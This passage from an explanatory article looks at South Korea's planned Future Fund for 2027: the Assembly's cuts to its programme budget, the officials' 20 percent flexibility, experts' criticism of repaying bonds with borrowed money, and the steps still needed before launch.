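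Across all programmes, the room for change fell from 13.6 trillion won in the draft to 7.8 trillion. The lower limit accounts for about 4.5 trillion won of this reduction, and the smaller programme budget for the other 1.3 trillion.

Officials also need money to pay for an increase, and in a fund with little spare cash they have to cut one item to raise another. The Future Fund will have a large reserve, and if officials can draw on it for increases, they could raise every item by 20 percent at the same time. Programme spending would then reach 46.8 trillion won, more than in the draft before the Assembly reduced it.

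Officials could do no more than this in one year, and they would have to explain it to the Assembly when they presented the next plan. They also could not use the 20 percent to start a programme the Assembly had not approved. The amount they control is therefore smaller than the opposition's slogan implied, but still larger than many supplementary budgets.

### Experts' verdicts

Hong Woo-hyung of Dongguk University told Park that 20 percent was not a small amount. Kim Woo-cheol of the University of Seoul criticised the new clause on repaying bonds. Kim said using the fund to repay bonds would make sense if the state had saved the money from a budget surplus, but a state that borrows to build up the fund is paying off debt with borrowed money.

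Kim is right that this is a roundabout way to reduce debt. It does little harm if the reserve has earned about as much as the bonds cost, but it would be simpler not to sell the bonds in the first place.

Other experts called the result a "reasonable compromise" that gave the government money to restructure the economy and the Assembly more control, while leaving room to use the reserve as conditions change. In the briefing *South Korea's 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026), the news service Korea Pro expected the extra household support to soften the effect of higher interest rates, but warned that the windfall might disappear from 2029.

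The final figures look better than the draft on the critics' measure, which is how far the reserve exceeds the general account's new borrowing. In the draft, the difference was only 4.3 trillion won. If the additional 5 trillion won cut applies to that account, its borrowing falls to 95.1 trillion and the difference grows to 34 trillion. Total spending rose, so most of the improvement comes from above-budget revenue in 2026 rather than spending restraint. The state will still borrow and save heavily in the same year, which was the economists' main objection.

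### Before the launch

The government must first promulgate the law, and it will presumably need a decree with the detailed rules. It also has to set up the management council and choose who will invest the reserve. In late November the budget ministry was still considering whether to use the public funds' investment pool temporarily. The target return, the permitted investments and who is responsible for losses also need to be settled, as the People Power Party pointed out in September.

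The fund will start 2027 with less than the projected 201.5 trillion won, because its largest source is tax that companies and households are forecast to pay during the year. Much of the corporate tax arrives only in the spring and autumn. The amount from 2026 also remains provisional until the government closes that year's accounts and covers shortfalls elsewhere. Ministries can start their programmes before all the money arrives, because they plan to spend 39.0 trillion won, less than a fifth of the total. The reserve will take longer to fill, and its final size depends on how much tax the chipmakers pay.
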